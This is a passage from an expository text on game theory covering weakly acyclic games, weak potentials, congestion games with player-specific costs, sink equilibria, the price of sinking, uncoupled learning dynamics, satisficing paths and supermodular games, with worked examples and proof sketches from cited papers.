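| **Heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Exit** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both players start with heads or tails and always choose a best response, they will cycle through the four upper-left profiles forever. But at (heads, tails), the row player could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by choosing exit, even though tails would give them 2. The column player could then go from 0 to 3 by also choosing exit, which would bring them both to the equilibrium. The game is therefore weakly acyclic, but not under best response.

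If we replace the 1 in the bottom row with 0, the row player no longer gains by choosing exit at (heads, tails). The equilibrium still exists, but no improving path leads to it from the four upper-left profiles, so the game is no longer weakly acyclic.

### A potential that rises along some paths

Weakly acyclic games have their own version of a potential. Milchtaich (2017), in *Priority Rules, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, defines a *weak potential* as a function that assigns a number to each profile so that every profile that is not an equilibrium has at least one improving move that raises the number. Players who make only improving moves that raise the number can't return to an earlier profile, so they end at an equilibrium. Conversely, every weakly acyclic game has a weak potential, because the function can assign each profile minus the number of moves on the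 shortest improving path from it to an equilibrium.

In the internet-routing game from the first section, for example, three nodes that send traffic directly or relay it can cycle through six profiles. But whenever at least one node relays, some relaying node gains by switching to direct. If all three relay, no traffic arrives, so any of them gains by switching. If one or two relay, at least one of them relays through a node that sends directly, and it would do better to send directly too. Minus the number of relaying nodes is therefore a weak potential, and the equilibrium is never more than three moves away. The cycle continues only because other nodes make improving moves from direct to relaying.

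Fabrikant and colleagues describe how a network could get into this cycle. Suppose the link between node 2 and the destination fails for a while. Node 2 then has to relay through node 1, node 1 settles on sending directly, and node 3 relays through node 2. When the link comes back, node 2 switches to sending directly, which puts the nodes at one of the six profiles.

Weak potentials also exist in games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting actions that are never a best response to anything the others might do. Apt and Simon's example is a contest in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize. Milchtaich constructs a weak potential by counting the rounds of deletion each action survives and averaging these counts over the actions in a profile. If the profile is not an equilibrium, a player whose action survives the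 fewest rounds can switch to a best response that survives more, which raises the average.

Games in which players move in sequence and see all earlier moves, such as chess, are also weakly acyclic if we treat each player's complete plan as a single action. For example, if player 1 can go left or right, player 2's plan specifies a reply to each. Best responses can still cycle in these games.

1. Player 1 is on the left and switches to the right, where player 2's planned reply is more generous.
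2. Player 2 improves the reply on the right for their own benefit. They also make the reply on the left more generous, which costs them nothing because player 1 isn't there.
3. Player 1 returns to the left, and player 2 does the same thing with the sides reversed.

This brings both players back to their original plans. Milchtaich credits Kukushkin with the result that improvements cannot cycle if players never change their plans for situations that play doesn't reach.

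### Drivers with different costs

Rosenthal's potential for congestion games requires all users of a resource to get the same payoff from it. Milchtaich's 1996 paper drops this assumption. Each of $n$ players chooses one of $r$ resources, and a player's payoff from a resource never rises as more players use it, but it can fall at a different rate for each player. The model also covers animals that choose between feeding grounds. In an experiment that Milchtaich cites, six sticklebacks were fed at both ends of a tank. On average, they divided themselves in proportion to the food supplied at each end, so that none could eat faster by switching.

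Every such game has an equilibrium. With only two resources, it also has the finite improvement property. With two players, better responses can cycle but best responses can't. With three players and three resources, best responses can cycle as well. The following costs satisfy Milchtaich's conditions for a cycle:

| | Favourite road | Back-up road |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1** | C | B |
| **Driver 2** | A | C |
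| **Driver 3** | B | A |

A driver's favourite road costs them 1 if they have it to themselves and 4 if they share it. Their back-up road costs 2 alone and 3 shared, and the remaining road always costs 10. Each driver's favourite is the next driver's back-up, with driver 1 following driver 3. So each driver wants to use their favourite when the next driver uses theirs, and their back-up when the next driver uses theirs.

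In one equilibrium all drivers are on their favourite roads and each pays 1, and in the other all are on their back-ups and each pays 2. Suppose instead that driver 1 is on their favourite and the other two are on their back-ups. Driver 1 could switch and pay 2 instead of 4, which would bring everyone to the back-up equilibrium. Driver 3 could switch and pay 1 instead of 2, which would leave only driver 2 on a back-up road. If the drivers move in the repeating order 3, 1, 2, they cycle through all six mixed arrangements forever.

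At each of these arrangements, exactly two drivers want to move, and one of the two moves leads to an equilibrium. If we choose who moves by tossing a fair coin each time, the drivers reach an equilibrium with probability 1. From the arrangement above, they end up on their back-ups with probability two thirds and on their favourites with probability one third.

Milchtaich proves that every game of this kind is weakly acyclic under best response, and that the shortest path to an equilibrium has at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$ moves, which is 18 for three drivers and three roads. The proof adds players one at a time. The last player stays fixed while the others reach an equilibrium among themselves, and may then switch to another resource.

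The resource they join now has one user too many, so someone may leave it for another resource, which then has one too many, and so on. Each player moves at most once in this chain. The resource that the last player left has a vacancy, which someone may fill, leaving a vacancy elsewhere. In this second chain nobody returns to a resource they have left, so each player moves at most $r-1$ times. With $k$ players, the two chains together have at most $rk$ moves, and summing this bound over $k$ from 1 to $n$ gives the total.

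The result depends on all players adding equally to congestion. If players also differ in how much they add, as lorries and bicycles do on a road, and there are more than two resources, the game may have no pure equilibrium.

### Equilibria in every subgame

Yamamori and Takahashi (2002) prove in *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition* that if every subgame of a two-player game has an equilibrium, then some path leads to an equilibrium, even if the players use only best responses. A *subgame* here is the game that remains after we remove some of the players' actions, leaving each player at least one. Every subgame of a finite potential game has an equilibrium, because the same potential applies to the profiles that remain.

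We can prove this by contradiction. Suppose a two-player game has a cluster of profiles with no equilibrium, where best responses can lead from any profile to any other but never out of the cluster. Both players must move within the cluster, because a player moving alone would stop after one best response. By assumption, the subgame containing only the actions used in the cluster has an equilibrium $(a, b)$.

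At some point player 1 switches to $a$. Since $a$ is a best response, only player 2 can gain by moving next, and all of player 2's best responses to $a$ lead to profiles in the cluster. Action $b$ is one of these best responses, because it does at least as well against $a$ as any other action in the subgame, so $(a, b)$ is in the cluster. Player 2 can't improve at $(a, b)$. Player 1 can't either, because an improving best response would lead to another profile in the cluster and so use an action in the subgame, and no action in the subgame does better than $a$ against $b$. So $(a, b)$ is an equilibrium of the whole game, which contradicts the assumption that the cluster has none.

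This argument fails with three players, because after player 1 moves, either of the others may want to move. Fabrikant and colleagues give a three-player game with two actions each in which every subgame has an equilibrium but six profiles form an inescapable cycle. The example relies on ties. Without ties, when each of three players has two actions, a single equilibrium in the whole game is enough for weak acyclicity. From any profile one deviation away from the equilibrium, a player can move straight to it, so an inescapable cycle could use only the other four profiles, which are the one opposite the equilibrium and its three neighbours. A path through those four can't form a loop. The routing game meets these conditions.

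With more actions or more players, counterexamples exist even without ties. Fabrikant and colleagues find them for three players whenever all three have at least three actions or two of them have at least four, and prove that there are none in smaller three-player games. With four or more players, two actions each are enough. In their four-player example, the players sit in a ring and each chooses 0 or 1:

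- if all choose 1, each gets 4;
- if one player alone chooses 1, the next player round the ring gets 2 and the others get 3;
- if two neighbours choose 1 and the others 0, the first of the two gets 2 and the others get 3;
- otherwise, each player gets 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0.

Suppose only player 1 chooses 1. Player 2 gains by also choosing 1, which raises their payoff from 2 to 3. Player 1 then has a payoff of 2 and gains by switching to 0, which leaves only player 2 choosing 1. The same thing happens with players 2 and 3, and so on around the ring. No other player can gain by switching at any step, so the players never reach the equilibrium where everyone chooses 1, although it would give them all higher payoffs.

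### Why extra equilibria can hurt

For any number of players, Fabrikant and colleagues prove that a game is weakly acyclic under best response if every subgame has exactly one equilibrium. The proof is by induction on the size of the subgame. Assume the result holds for all smaller games, and suppose best responses from some profile $s$ can't reach the game's only equilibrium $e$. Consider the subgame that contains only the actions used in profiles reachable from $s$. There are two possibilities.

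*The subgame doesn't contain $e$.* It is then smaller than the whole game, so by assumption players starting at $s$ can reach its equilibrium $e'$ by best responses within it. These moves are also best responses in the whole game, because the subgame includes every best response that players can make from a reachable profile. But $e'$ isn't an equilibrium of the whole game, so some player has a best response that improves on it. This move leads to a profile that is also reachable from $s$, so the player's new action is in the subgame. This contradicts $e'$ being an equilibrium there.

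*The subgame contains $e$.* Any player with more than one action uses the same action as in $e$ in some reachable profile. If we fix one such player's action there and let the others play, we get a smaller game in which $e$ is the only equilibrium. By assumption, the others can then reach $e$ by best responses, which contradicts the assumption that $e$ is unreachable from $s$.

The second case shows how additional equilibria in a subgame can keep players from reaching $e$. In the ring game, suppose we hold player 1 at 1, their equilibrium action, while the others start at 0. Player 2 switches to 1, and then none of the three free players wants to move. They have reached an equilibrium of the subgame, but not the one where everyone chooses 1. Once we release player 1, that player switches to 0 and the cycle continues. If the subgame had only one equilibrium, the others could not have settled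 anywhere else.

### How much control over the order is enough?

Weak acyclicity guarantees that a path to an equilibrium exists, but not that the players will follow it. Apt and Simon ask what a scheduler needs to know to bring play to an equilibrium. The scheduler picks who moves but not which improvement that player makes, and succeeds only if every path that could result is finite.

A scheduler who knows the whole history of play can do no better than one who looks only at the current profile. To see why, mark all the equilibria. Then mark every profile where the scheduler can name a player whose every improvement leads to a marked profile, and repeat until no more profiles can be marked. If this marks every profile, the scheduler can succeed by always naming such a player. If some profiles remain unmarked, then at each of them, whoever the scheduler names has an improvement that leads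 to another unmarked profile, so play can go on forever.

A scheduler that sees only which players could improve, and not their current actions, may have too little information to lead play to an equilibrium. In Apt and Simon's three-by-three game with better responses, both players could improve at more than one profile, and such a scheduler cannot tell these profiles apart. If it always picks the row player when both could improve, play can cycle. If it always picks the column player, play can follow the mirror image of that cycle. A scheduler that sees the current profile can pick the column player at (top, right) and the row player at (bottom, left). In each case, the chosen player's only improvement leads to the equilibrium.

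A fixed priority list needs even less judgement from the scheduler, who picks the first player on the list who could improve. Every such list leads the three drivers above to an equilibrium, although a rotation may not. Their cycle continues only if, whenever both drivers in a pair want to move, driver 3 goes before driver 1, driver 1 before driver 2, and driver 2 before driver 3, and no list can rank them this way. Apt and Simon report that every priority list also leads to an equilibrium in all of Milchtaich's congestion games if the players use best responses.

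In two-player games, controlling the order of moves doesn't help players who use best responses. After the first best response, at most one player wants to move at any time, so the scheduler has no choice to make. This is why no scheduler can guarantee an equilibrium in the tie game above.

If several players move at once, weak acyclicity alone does not guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt with mismatched hunters. When all three drivers respond together from a mixed arrangement, each copies the next one's choice between favourite and back-up, so the arrangement rotates. Inertia solves this, as it did for the hunters, because it gives every path of single moves a positive probability.

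Young obtained a similar result for players who all move at once but respond to random, incomplete samples of others' recent actions. Because their samples can differ, one player may change actions while the others keep theirs, much as happens with inertia.

### Sink equilibria

In a game that isn't weakly acyclic, players may never reach an equilibrium. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) introduced the *sink equilibrium* to describe where they go instead. It is a set of profiles that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. The paper uses the best-response graph, but the definition also works for better responses. A pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single profile. In matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, all four profiles form one sink equilibrium. In the version with an exit, the best-response graph has two sink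 equilibria, the four-profile cycle and (exit, exit), but the better-response graph has only (exit, exit).

Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. To find one, we put two profiles in the same group exactly when each can reach the other. The arrows between groups can't form a cycle, because then all the groups on the cycle would be a single group. A path that follows these arrows therefore never returns to a group it has left. Since there are finitely many groups, the path must reach one that no arrow leaves, which is a sink equilibrium.

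This also shows that some path leads from every profile to a sink equilibrium. Suppose players move at random, each player who could improve has a fixed positive chance of moving next, and every best response has a positive chance when there are ties. Then play reaches a sink equilibrium with probability 1, by the same argument as for equilibria in weakly acyclic games. Players never leave it, and if it contains more than one profile, they visit all of them again and again.

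A game is weakly acyclic if and only if every sink equilibrium of its better-response graph is a single profile. Those single profiles are pure equilibria, and a path leads to one of them from every profile. If a sink equilibrium contains several profiles, none of them is a pure equilibrium, because no arrow leaves a pure equilibrium and so it could not reach the others. Players who start there can never reach a pure equilibrium. The same equivalence holds for best responses. Checking for sink equilibria with several profiles is computationally intractable in many classes of games, as Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) prove in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*.

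Sink equilibria may also help to predict the outcomes of other learning processes. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, identify a property of sink equilibria called pseudoconvexity. When sink equilibria have this property, they precisely determine the attractors of learning, which are the sets of outcomes towards which play tends. The cases covered include potential games and games of pure conflict.

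### The price of sinking

The *price of anarchy* measures how much players lose by acting selfishly. It is the best possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. But this ratio can mislead if players never reach a Nash equilibrium. Goemans and colleagues therefore define the *price of sinking*, which uses the worst sink equilibrium instead:

$$\text{price of sinking} = \frac{\text{best possible total}}{\min_Q \sum_{a \in Q} \pi_Q(a)\,V(a)}.$$

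Here $Q$ is a sink equilibrium, $V(a)$ is the total payoff at profile $a$, and $\pi_Q(a)$ is the long-run share of time that play spends at $a$ when a player chosen uniformly at random best-responds at each step. In matching pennies with an exit, the total is 2 at every profile in the cycle and 6 at (exit, exit), so the price of sinking is $6/2 = 3$, even though the only pure equilibrium achieves the best possible total.

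Goemans and colleagues construct a game with a much larger gap. Each of $n$ players can act responsibly, which always gives a payoff of 1, or choose one of several irresponsible actions. If any players act irresponsibly, exactly one of them wins 2 and the other irresponsible players get 0. The winner depends on everyone's actions, and a player who knows the others' actions can always find an irresponsible action that wins.

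The best possible total payoff is $n+1$, with one irresponsible player who wins 2 and $n-1$ responsible players who get 1 each. But a player's best response is always the winning irresponsible action, because it gives 2 and the responsible action gives only 1. Once every player has moved, all of them are irresponsible and stay that way. The total is then 2 at every step, so the price of sinking is $(n+1)/2$.

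The price of anarchy doesn't measure how badly best-response dynamics can do in this game. The game has no pure equilibrium, but it has mixed ones. In these, every player expects at least 1, because they could get that by acting responsibly. The expected total is therefore at least $n$, and the price of anarchy is at most $(n+1)/n$. For 99 players, the best total is 100 and every mixed equilibrium gives at least 99, but best responses lead to a total of 2. Mixed equilibria do better because players who randomise are hard to predict, so no irresponsible action is likely to win, whereas in best-response dynamics the player who moves knows exactly what the others are doing.

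The price of sinking is not always this high. Goemans and colleagues also study routing games in which some players send more traffic than others. These games can lack a pure equilibrium even with two players. But if the delay on each link is a polynomial in its traffic, the price of sinking has an upper limit that depends only on the polynomial's degree, not on the number of players. When a player switches routes, the delay this adds for the others is at most the player's own delay after the switch times a factor that depends only on the degree. If total delay is far above the minimum, players on average save more by best-responding than they add to the others' delay, so random best responses tend to reduce the total.

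These figures are based on the assumptions that players look no further than their next move and that each is equally likely to move next. Goemans and colleagues call the first assumption very restrictive and often unrealistic. The second affects the price of sinking because changing each player's chance of moving next can change how much time players spend at each profile. It doesn't change which profiles belong to a sink equilibrium, as long as every player keeps a positive chance of moving.

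## Can another rule of revision reach an equilibrium when best responses cannot?

Players who always choose a best response can cycle forever in a game that has an equilibrium. They might escape if they sometimes chose something else. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
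|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (top, left). At (middle, centre), the column player can improve only by moving to right. The row player then moves to bottom, the column player to centre, and the row player back to middle. No improving path leaves these four profiles, so the game isn't weakly acyclic. To leave them, a player has to make a move that lowers their own payoff. For example, if the column player moves from centre to left, their payoff falls from 1 to 0. The row player can then raise their own payoff from 0 to 9 by moving to top, which reaches the equilibrium.

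This escape is a *satisficing path*, where a player who is best-responding keeps their action. Anyone else may switch to any action, better or worse, and several players may switch at once. Players can follow a satisficing path by having everyone who isn't best-responding choose among their actions with equal probability. In this game, players who start in the cycle and use this rule reach (top, left) after 24 rounds on average.

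Hart and Mas-Colell prove in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006) that the same rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every two-player game that has one, provided that best responses are unique. A player who isn't best-responding may pick their equilibrium action while the other player keeps their current action. If the other player isn't yet playing their equilibrium action, they are no longer best-responding, because that action is now their only best response. They may pick it in the next round.

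### Players who know only their own payoffs

A rule that works in every game is easy to write down if it can depend on everyone's payoffs, because it can assign each player their part of an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore study *uncoupled* rules, under which a player's behaviour may depend on their own payoffs and on what others have done, but not on others' payoffs. They also require the rule to be *stationary*, meaning it doesn't change over time, and at first they let players remember only the last round. If the players have just played profile $a$, player $i$ then chooses their next action with probabilities given by some function $f_i(a; u_i)$. The random rule above has this form.

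No rule of this form leads to a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. Hart and Mas-Colell prove this with a game that we can read as another version of matching pennies with an exit:

| | Heads | Tails | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Exit** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (exit, exit). Suppose some rule of this form always works.

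1. *A player who is best-responding must stay put.* At (heads, heads), the row player has 1 and is best-responding. For all they know, the column player gets 1 from heads and 0 from anything else, which would make (heads, heads) the only equilibrium. In that game, the rule has to keep the row player at heads, or play would never settle. The row player has the same payoffs and the same memory in both games, so the rule must keep them at heads here too. The same argument works at every other profile, because we can always choose payoffs for the other player that make the current profile the only pure equilibrium.
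2. *The players can never both exit.* At every profile except (exit, exit), one player has 1 and is best-responding, while the other has 0. Only the player with 0 can move, so they can't both exit in the same round. If one of them exits first, that player has 0 and the other has 1, so the other stays put and never follows.

The first step restricts the players to satisficing paths, none of which leads to the equilibrium in this game. Yongacoglu and Hickey's paper uses the same game, with different labels, to show that a pure equilibrium can exist even when no satisficing path of pure actions leads to it.

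The example relies on ties, since a player whose opponent has exited gets 1 whatever they do. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that in a two-player game, satisficing paths lead to a pure equilibrium from any starting point if at least one player would lose by deviating from it. With three players, an equilibrium can be unreachable even without ties. In Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player game, all best responses are unique and everyone gets 6 if all three exit. But if the players start with a mixture of heads and tails, only one player at a time has a reason to move. If that player exits, the other two are still best-responding, so at most one player is ever at the exit.

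### What a second round of memory changes

If players remember two rounds instead of one, an uncoupled and stationary rule can find a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Hart and Mas-Colell give this rule for each player:

- if everyone did the same thing in the last two rounds, and your action is a best response, repeat it;
- otherwise, choose one of your actions at random.

No player can tell alone whether a profile is an equilibrium, but the players can find out together by repeating it. If it is an equilibrium, everyone keeps repeating it. If not, at least one player chooses at random and sooner or later plays a different action. Until they settle, the players always have some chance of playing an equilibrium twice in a row within a few rounds, so with probability 1 they eventually do.

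The earlier argument no longer applies because a player who is already best-responding can change actions whenever the last two rounds differ. This freedom doesn't disturb an equilibrium that the players have already repeated.

In the exit game, the rule takes about 100 rounds on average to settle. It becomes very slow in larger games. If ten players have two actions each and only one of their 1,024 profiles is an equilibrium, they need about a million rounds to hit it twice in a row. Hart and Mas-Colell describe their procedures as forms of exhaustive search and think free experimentation is essential to the procedures' success.

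Even a rule that only forbids players from choosing their currently worst action fails to reach equilibrium in some games. In a game due to Jordan, three players each have two actions. Player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, player 2 the opposite of player 3, and player 3 the opposite of player 1. With only two actions, a player who avoids the worse one is best-responding, and best responses don't converge to this game's only equilibrium, in which everyone tosses a fair coin.

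Mixed equilibria like this one are harder to find. Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who remember enough rounds can make the long-run frequencies of their actions approximate an equilibrium. But if they remember only a fixed number of recent rounds, no uncoupled and stationary rule can make the probabilities they use in each round approximate an equilibrium in every game. Players who randomise will sometimes, by chance, play the same profile in every round they remember. A player who is best-responding there can't tell whether this happened by chance or because the profile is the only equilibrium, and the two cases call for different probabilities. Players with finite memory can overcome this if they can store what they have found permanently.

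### Gradual adjustment

Hart and Mas-Colell first found the problem in rules under which players adjust their mixed strategies smoothly over time. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no such uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. The proof requires small disturbances at the equilibrium to die out at an exponential rate.

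One of their examples is Jordan's game. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses their first action, so that the equilibrium is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A small change in player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, where $y$ can be any number close to $\tfrac12$. Player 1 must be at rest there in the altered game. Since player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest there in the original game. So if $x_1$ moves slightly away from $\tfrac12$ while the other probabilities stay at $\tfrac12$, the rule does not move it back, and the same is true of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

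This makes all the diagonal entries $\partial \dot{x}_i / \partial x_i$ of the rule's matrix of derivatives zero at the equilibrium. The eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as they must for disturbances to die out exponentially.

Earlier impossibility results covered best-response dynamics and other rules that roughly improve payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, and they explain the failure to reach equilibrium by the players' lack of information.

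As with discrete rounds, memory helps. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, let each player track extra variables that can reflect past play. For any isolated equilibrium in which players use all their actions, some uncoupled rule of this kind leads to it from nearby starting points. But every such rule fails in some other game.

### A limit that does not depend on information

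*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that some rules fail to converge to equilibrium even if the players know everything about the game. The theorem covers deterministic rules under which the current mixed profile determines where play goes next and nearby profiles move to nearby profiles. Every equilibrium, pure or mixed, must be a rest point. Such a rule *converges* in the paper's sense if there is a continuous function $V$ that falls along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set.

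In some games, no such rule converges. Their example is a game by Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria, which form a ring: (top, left), (top, right), (middle, right), (middle, centre), (bottom, centre), (bottom, left), and back to (top, left). At each one, one player can switch actions to reach the next without changing their own payoff. Any mix of that player's two actions also gives an equilibrium, so the ring is continuous.

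The proof uses algebraic topology, but we can picture it with a rubber sheet stretched across the ring of equilibria in the space of mixed profiles. As the rule moves the points of the sheet, the ring stays in place because equilibria are rest points. If $V$ falls everywhere else, there is a time by which every point of the sheet is close to the ring. That would leave a hole in the middle of the sheet, which is impossible because a continuous rule can't tear it.

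In this game, a single ordinary best response leads to an equilibrium from each of the three other pure profiles. The theorem doesn't apply to best responses because they jump from one action to another.

The theorem also depends on its demanding definition of convergence. One possible rule picks an equilibrium $y$ in advance and moves play straight toward it, at a speed proportional to the players' total possible gain from best-responding. Play stops if it meets another equilibrium on the way, so it always approaches some equilibrium, even in the ring game. But players who start next to one equilibrium may travel to another. The rule therefore doesn't converge in the required sense, because $V$ would have to fall along the way, yet it has the same value at both equilibria.

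In *nondegenerate* games, which are almost all games, equilibria are isolated and this rule does converge. But someone must find $y$ first, and no known method finds it efficiently in all games. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule for these games is similarly hard to find.

The impossibility also extends to approximate equilibria. If all approximate equilibria must be rest points too, and the approximation is close enough, no rule converges in the ring game or in any game with sufficiently similar payoffs. The theorem does not apply to random rules. Players who keep jumping to random mixed profiles will eventually come as close to an equilibrium as we like, though this can take exponentially long.

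### A path from every start

No satisficing path leads to the equilibrium of the exit game if players use only pure actions, but one does if they can use mixed strategies. Suppose both players start at heads, so that the row player is best-responding and the column player isn't. The column player switches to playing tails with probability 0.9 and heads with probability 0.1. Their expected payoff is now 0.9, which is less than the 1 they would get from always playing tails, so they are still free to move. The row player now gets 0.1 from heads and could get 0.9 from tails, so they are free to move too. Both can then switch to exit, which is the equilibrium.

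*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that in every finite game, a satisficing path of mixed profiles leads from any starting profile to a Nash equilibrium, which may be mixed. On a satisficing path, players who are already best responding keep their strategies, while the others may switch to any strategy. This constraint comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where many algorithms keep a strategy that is doing well and experiment otherwise.

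A player is *satisfied* if they are best-responding and *unsatisfied* if not. The proof starts by making more players unsatisfied, because this leaves more of them free to move. The unsatisfied players change their strategies so that they all remain unsatisfied and at least one satisfied player becomes unsatisfied, and they repeat this until no such change is possible. There are then two cases.

*Nobody is satisfied.* Everyone is free to move, so they all jump to an equilibrium.

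*Some players are still satisfied.* With their strategies held fixed, the unsatisfied players face a smaller game among themselves. This game has a Nash equilibrium, and they jump to it, which gives a profile $x^*$. Everyone who moved is now satisfied, but we still have to show that the players who stayed put are too.

To do this, we approach $x^*$ through profiles at which all the movers are unsatisfied. Go back to the profile before the jump and let each mover put a very small probability on every action. If the change is small enough, they all remain unsatisfied. Call this profile $w$, and consider the points on the line between $x^*$ and $w$:

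$$z_\lambda = (1-\lambda)x^* + \lambda w.$$

For $\lambda > 0$, each mover uses all their actions at $z_\lambda$, so they can be satisfied only if all these actions give the same payoff. The difference in payoff between any two of a mover's actions is a polynomial in $\lambda$. If a mover were satisfied at infinitely many values of $\lambda$, these polynomials would be zero everywhere, and the mover would also be satisfied at $w$, where $\lambda = 1$. But no mover is satisfied at $w$, so each is satisfied at only finitely many points on the line. Every mover is therefore unsatisfied at all points close enough to $x^*$, except perhaps $x^*$ itself.

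At those points, the players who did not change their actions are all satisfied, because otherwise the first stage of the proof could have continued. Payoffs are continuous, so these players are also satisfied at $x^*$, and so $x^*$ is an equilibrium of the whole game. Each step before the last adds at least one unsatisfied player, so with $n$ players the path has at most $n$ steps.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that the moves on their path depend on the whole game, so a rule that produces them isn't uncoupled. The rule usually isn't continuous either, so Milionis's theorem doesn't apply. The last step can require every player to jump to an equilibrium, and finding one may take a prohibitive amount of computation.

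Players who know only their own payoffs would have to find the path by trial and error. With pure actions, this works whenever satisficing paths lead to a pure equilibrium from every profile, because there are only finitely many actions to try. But there are infinitely many mixed strategies, and players who draw them at random from a continuous range have zero probability of hitting a particular equilibrium exactly.

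Players might reach an approximate equilibrium if they stopped whenever they were within some small $\varepsilon$ of a best response. But then nearly satisfied players must also stay put, which rules out some of the moves the proof relies on. In the exit game with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the column player would have to stop after the first step. Yongacoglu and colleagues leave open whether a path to an approximate equilibrium always exists under this stricter constraint.

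## Which equilibria lie open from a given start when actions reinforce one another?

A messaging service is worth more to each user when more people use it, and depositors have more reason to withdraw their money from a bank when others are doing so. In games like these, higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the rest. Players can reach different equilibria from the same start, but we can find the lowest and highest of these without tracing every path.

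### Supermodular games

Each player's actions are ordered from low to high. We write $x \le y$ if no player's action is higher in profile $x$ than in profile $y$. Profiles $x$ and $y$ are *incomparable* if one player's action is higher in $x$ and another's is higher in $y$.

A game is *supermodular* if a player's gain from switching to a higher action never shrinks when the others raise their actions. For any two actions $l_i < h_i$ of player $i$, and any $x_{-i} \le y_{-i}$,

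$$u_i(h_i, y_{-i}) - u_i(l_i, y_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(h_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(l_i, x_{-i}).$$

The stag hunt is supermodular if we treat stag as the higher action, because a hunter who switches from hare to stag loses 3 if the other hunts hare but gains 1 if the other hunts stag. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) lists many supermodular economic models, including arms races, bank runs, the adoption of new technology and some forms of price competition. The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) cites a study of Belgian manufacturers that found strategic complementarity in the prices of large firms but not small ones.

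Whether a game is supermodular can depend on how we order the actions. When one of Cournot's two spring owners sells more, the other wants to sell less. But if we rank one owner's outputs from high to low, a move up either ranking makes the other owner want to move up too, and the game becomes supermodular. This doesn't work for three owners, because at least two of them would have to share a ranking, and each of those two would still want to move down when the other moves up. It also doesn't work for matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other doesn't, because reversing one player's order only swaps these roles.

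If best responses are unique, supermodularity implies that a player's best response never falls when the others raise their actions. Players can still cycle, as the three drivers with favourite and back-up roads do when they move in certain orders. Their game is supermodular if we leave out the road that always costs 10 and treat each driver's favourite as the higher action.

### The lowest and highest equilibria of the whole game

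Every finite supermodular game has an equilibrium. Players reach one if they all start at their lowest actions and best-respond one at a time, choosing the lowest best response if several tie. The first player to move can only go up, which makes higher actions more attractive to the others. Nobody ever wants to go back down, so actions rise until they reach an equilibrium.

Play can't rise past any other equilibrium $e$. As long as the current profile is no higher than $e$, the mover's lowest best response is no higher than it would be at $e$, and so no higher than the mover's action in $e$. The equilibrium it reaches is therefore the lowest in the game. If everyone starts at their highest action instead, play falls to the highest equilibrium by the same argument.

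Vives and Vravosinos credit Topkis with proving in 1979 that supermodular games have a lowest and a highest equilibrium. They credit Vives and Zhou with showing that the equilibria form a *complete lattice*. In a finite game, this means that for any two equilibria, there is a lowest equilibrium among those at least as high as both, and a highest among those at most as high as both. If every player also benefits when others choose higher actions, everyone likes the highest equilibrium best, as both hunters like stag-stag.

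Milgrom and Roberts used the lowest and highest equilibria to bound what players do in the long run. They found best-response dynamics unsatisfying as a model of learning because players expect others to repeat their last actions, even when this keeps proving wrong. So they studied a much wider class of *adaptive* processes, in which players eventually choose only actions they could justify by what the others have done recently. Suppose a firm has seen one rival charge 2 and then 3, and another charge 5 and then 4. The firm may choose any price that is a best response to some belief that the first rival will charge between 2 and 3 and the second between 4 and 5.

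Milgrom and Roberts proved that in a finite supermodular game, every adaptive process eventually stays between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. No player has a reason to go below their lowest best response to everyone else's lowest action. Once all players have stopped doing so, the lowest actions still in use are higher, which gives everyone a reason to avoid more of the low actions. This continues until the lowest actions in use are those of the lowest equilibrium. The highest actions in use fall to those of the highest equilibrium in the same way. If the game has only one equilibrium, play must converge to it, even if the players move simultaneously.

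These bounds apply to every starting profile, but Milgrom and Roberts point out that they can be too wide to be useful. In the stag hunt, the lowest and highest profiles are both equilibria, so the bounds rule out no profiles.

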